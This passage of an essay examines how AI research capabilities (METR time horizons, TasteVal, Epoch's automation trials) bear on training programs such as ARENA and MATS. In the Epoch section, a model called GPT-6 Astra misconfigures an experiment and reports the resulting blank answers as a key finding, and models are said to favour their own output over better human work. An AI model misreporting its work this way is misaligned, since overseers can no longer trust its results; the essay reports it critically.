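METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, these models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

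The particle physicist who starts MATS in January 2027 might take her first safety job in February 2028, 15 months after those results. If the trend continues, the horizon will then be

27 × 2^(15 / 3.6) ≈ 490 hours

That is about twelve working weeks, as long as her whole fellowship. If progress slows to half that pace, the horizon will still be about 114 hours, or almost three weeks. Neither figure is a safe prediction, and both apply only to tasks whose answers someone can check.

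People who work with AI also benefit from better models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8x speedup. Because METR randomized which model participants used and not how much training they had, the speedup doesn't show how much their own knowledge helped.

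Models did much worse when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Deciding what is worth testing is harder to automate than writing 300 questions and the Inspect code to run them. A student who learns only to write the questions and code in ARENA's evaluations week has learned something a model already does well.

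### Choosing experiments

Employers hoped that people would go on supplying research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested one part of it, which is designing experiments and learning from the results once someone else has chosen the problem. A model or a human expert described each experiment in words, and the same AI coding agent carried it out, so the test depended little on coding skill. There were eight tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one AI chip. For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn took the best expert's attempt and calculated

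compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time, for the same score

Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours of computing (40 / 2.3) to match what the expert achieved in 40. The margin of error is wide, from about 9 to 35 hours, but even the upper end is below the expert's 40. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

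Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 of the AI systems' submissions by novelty, and it found none with a newly invented component. The human experts didn't invent any either. Of their submissions, 20% adjusted an existing recipe, 72% combined published parts, and 8% changed a part. Knowing many recipes is evidently useful for this kind of work, but a model has read about far more of them than any student.

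The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and reported the results in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The two best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing such short outputs that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

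A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard on any task, though Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Models appear good at designing experiments in Jaffe and Sherburn's results but poor at it in Epoch's, possibly because a model in TasteVal gets a reliable score after every experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, but a drop is consistent with what Epoch found.

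ARENA's choice of exercises and Neel Nanda's advice to newcomers both favor skills with fast feedback. This is a problem because fast, reliable feedback also makes a skill easier to train into a model, so the methods that are easiest to teach are likely to be among the first that AI systems do well.

### Running a method and checking it

The simplest conclusion is that knowing the standard methods is losing its value. A fellow who applies activation patching to one more model, or builds one more evaluation in Inspect, competes with an AI agent that may need only an afternoon. Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch has now partly automated that step of its daily work. Other tasks will probably be automated one at a time, likely starting with the simple ones that employers used to give to newcomers.

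The opposing argument is that someone has to check the AI systems' work. Suppose an agent reports a probe that detects lies with 95% accuracy. A person who has trained probes may ask whether the lies in the test set were longer than the true statements, and whether a word count would have done as well. Someone who has built an evaluation and seen blank answers would probably have caught GPT-6 Astra's mistake in minutes.

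This argument is right for now, but it supports experience more than it supports a short course. The engineers in Teichman's interviews who spotted bad AI code had typically worked for years. ARENA's exercises have known answers and teach little of this skill. ARENA could change that fairly easily by giving students an AI agent's finished analysis with a few planted errors and asking them to find the errors before they run any code.

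Even if checking remains valuable, the field may need fewer people to do it. If one researcher can supervise ten agents, the same amount of research takes fewer people, and new jobs depend on whether organizations want much more research than they have now. Models will also get better at checking. Their bias toward their own output is a good reason not to rely on them for checking yet, but that bias may not last through a newcomer's career.

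### Standard research at a much larger scale

AI systems could also carry out standard methods far more often than any training program's graduates could. An Opus 5.5 attempt at a TasteVal task cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The roughly $30,000 PIBBSS needs for an extra fellow would pay for about 106 such attempts. A TasteVal task is much narrower than a fellowship project, but many standard experiments are no harder than a TasteVal task.

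If agents mostly reuse existing ideas, they could narrow the field more than ARENA or MATS has. But they could also expose weak methods sooner by running experiments quickly. An agent might have compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes within days instead of 18 months, if someone had thought to ask for the comparison.

A large number of experiments also produces many false results. Suppose agents try 1,000 ideas for detecting deception, of which 50 really work. If each test correctly passes 80% of the good ideas and wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones, the results are

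- **Good ideas that pass:** 0.80 × 50 = 40
- **Bad ideas that pass:** 0.05 × 950 ≈ 48

More than half of the apparent successes are false. If the errors in the two tests are unrelated, repeating the test on fresh data leaves 0.80 × 40 = 32 good ideas and two or three bad ones. So a person who knows when to insist on a second test could help the field more than one who can run the first test a little faster.

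If agents can run standard experiments at almost no cost, a new question or a better test becomes more valuable, because agents can follow it up immediately. That would strengthen the case for programs that look for new research directions, but a program that produces many new ideas will also need people who can tell when an agent's results support one of them.

### Self-study times at ARENA

ARENA participants' estimates of how long they would have needed to learn the material alone offer a small test of whether AI has already made standard methods easier to learn. For the interpretability week, the average fell from 3.5 weeks in September 2025, when ARENA held its sixth round, to 3.2 and then 2.4 weeks in the next two. Better AI tutors and coding agents could explain this, but the other subjects don't show the same pattern:

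| Round | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Neural network basics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 3.1 weeks | 2.7 weeks | 1.3 weeks | 2.2 weeks |
| September 2025 | 3.5 weeks | 3.3 weeks | 1.5 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| January 2026 | 3.2 weeks | 3.0 weeks | 1.6 weeks | 1.6 weeks |
| June 2026 | 2.4 weeks | 3.3 weeks | 1.3 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

Between January and June 2026, the estimate for interpretability fell by 0.8 weeks, while those for reinforcement learning and neural network basics rose. An AI system that can explain attention heads can also explain PPO, so AI help alone should have lowered all three estimates. The decline also started from an unusually high point, as the 3.1 weeks ARENA recorded in spring 2025 shows.

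The participants changed too. Nearly half of the June group had doctorates or were working toward them, compared with about a quarter in January, and they may have been more confident about learning from difficult papers alone. ARENA had also expanded its interpretability week since January, making it too long for some of the June group to finish, and the group rated its final skill lower than January's did. If they learned less, they would have needed less time to learn it alone. But the September group rated its final skill lower still and gave the highest time estimate, so differences in how much people learned don't explain every round either. With fewer than 30 people in each group, much of the variation between rounds could be chance.

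ARENA could learn more by asking participants whether their estimates assume help from AI. The June participants clearly expected to use AI, since lessons on AI coding agents were among their most frequent requests. They wanted these lessons in addition to the existing exercises, so the requests don't show that they considered those exercises obsolete.

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a MATS research manager who had taken the course and taught on it, calls for a bigger change. It argues that exercises with ready-made tests remove the uncertainty and decisions that make research hard. Applicants would learn the main exercises beforehand. The course would open with an optional week on current tools, including AI coding agents, followed by four one-week research projects.

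James Hindmarch, who runs ARENA's program, replied that such projects would probably be more effective for people who already knew the material. But he thought it would be hard to find enough applicants, because people generally struggle to get through the exercises alone. He added that there were already many research programs and relatively few that teach skills. Another commenter expected participants to arrive rusty and spend hours fixing problems with their tools, so they would still need teaching assistants. The manager had asked Gemini and Claude to find weaknesses in the plan, and later added a note that the human commenters had raised the strongest objections.
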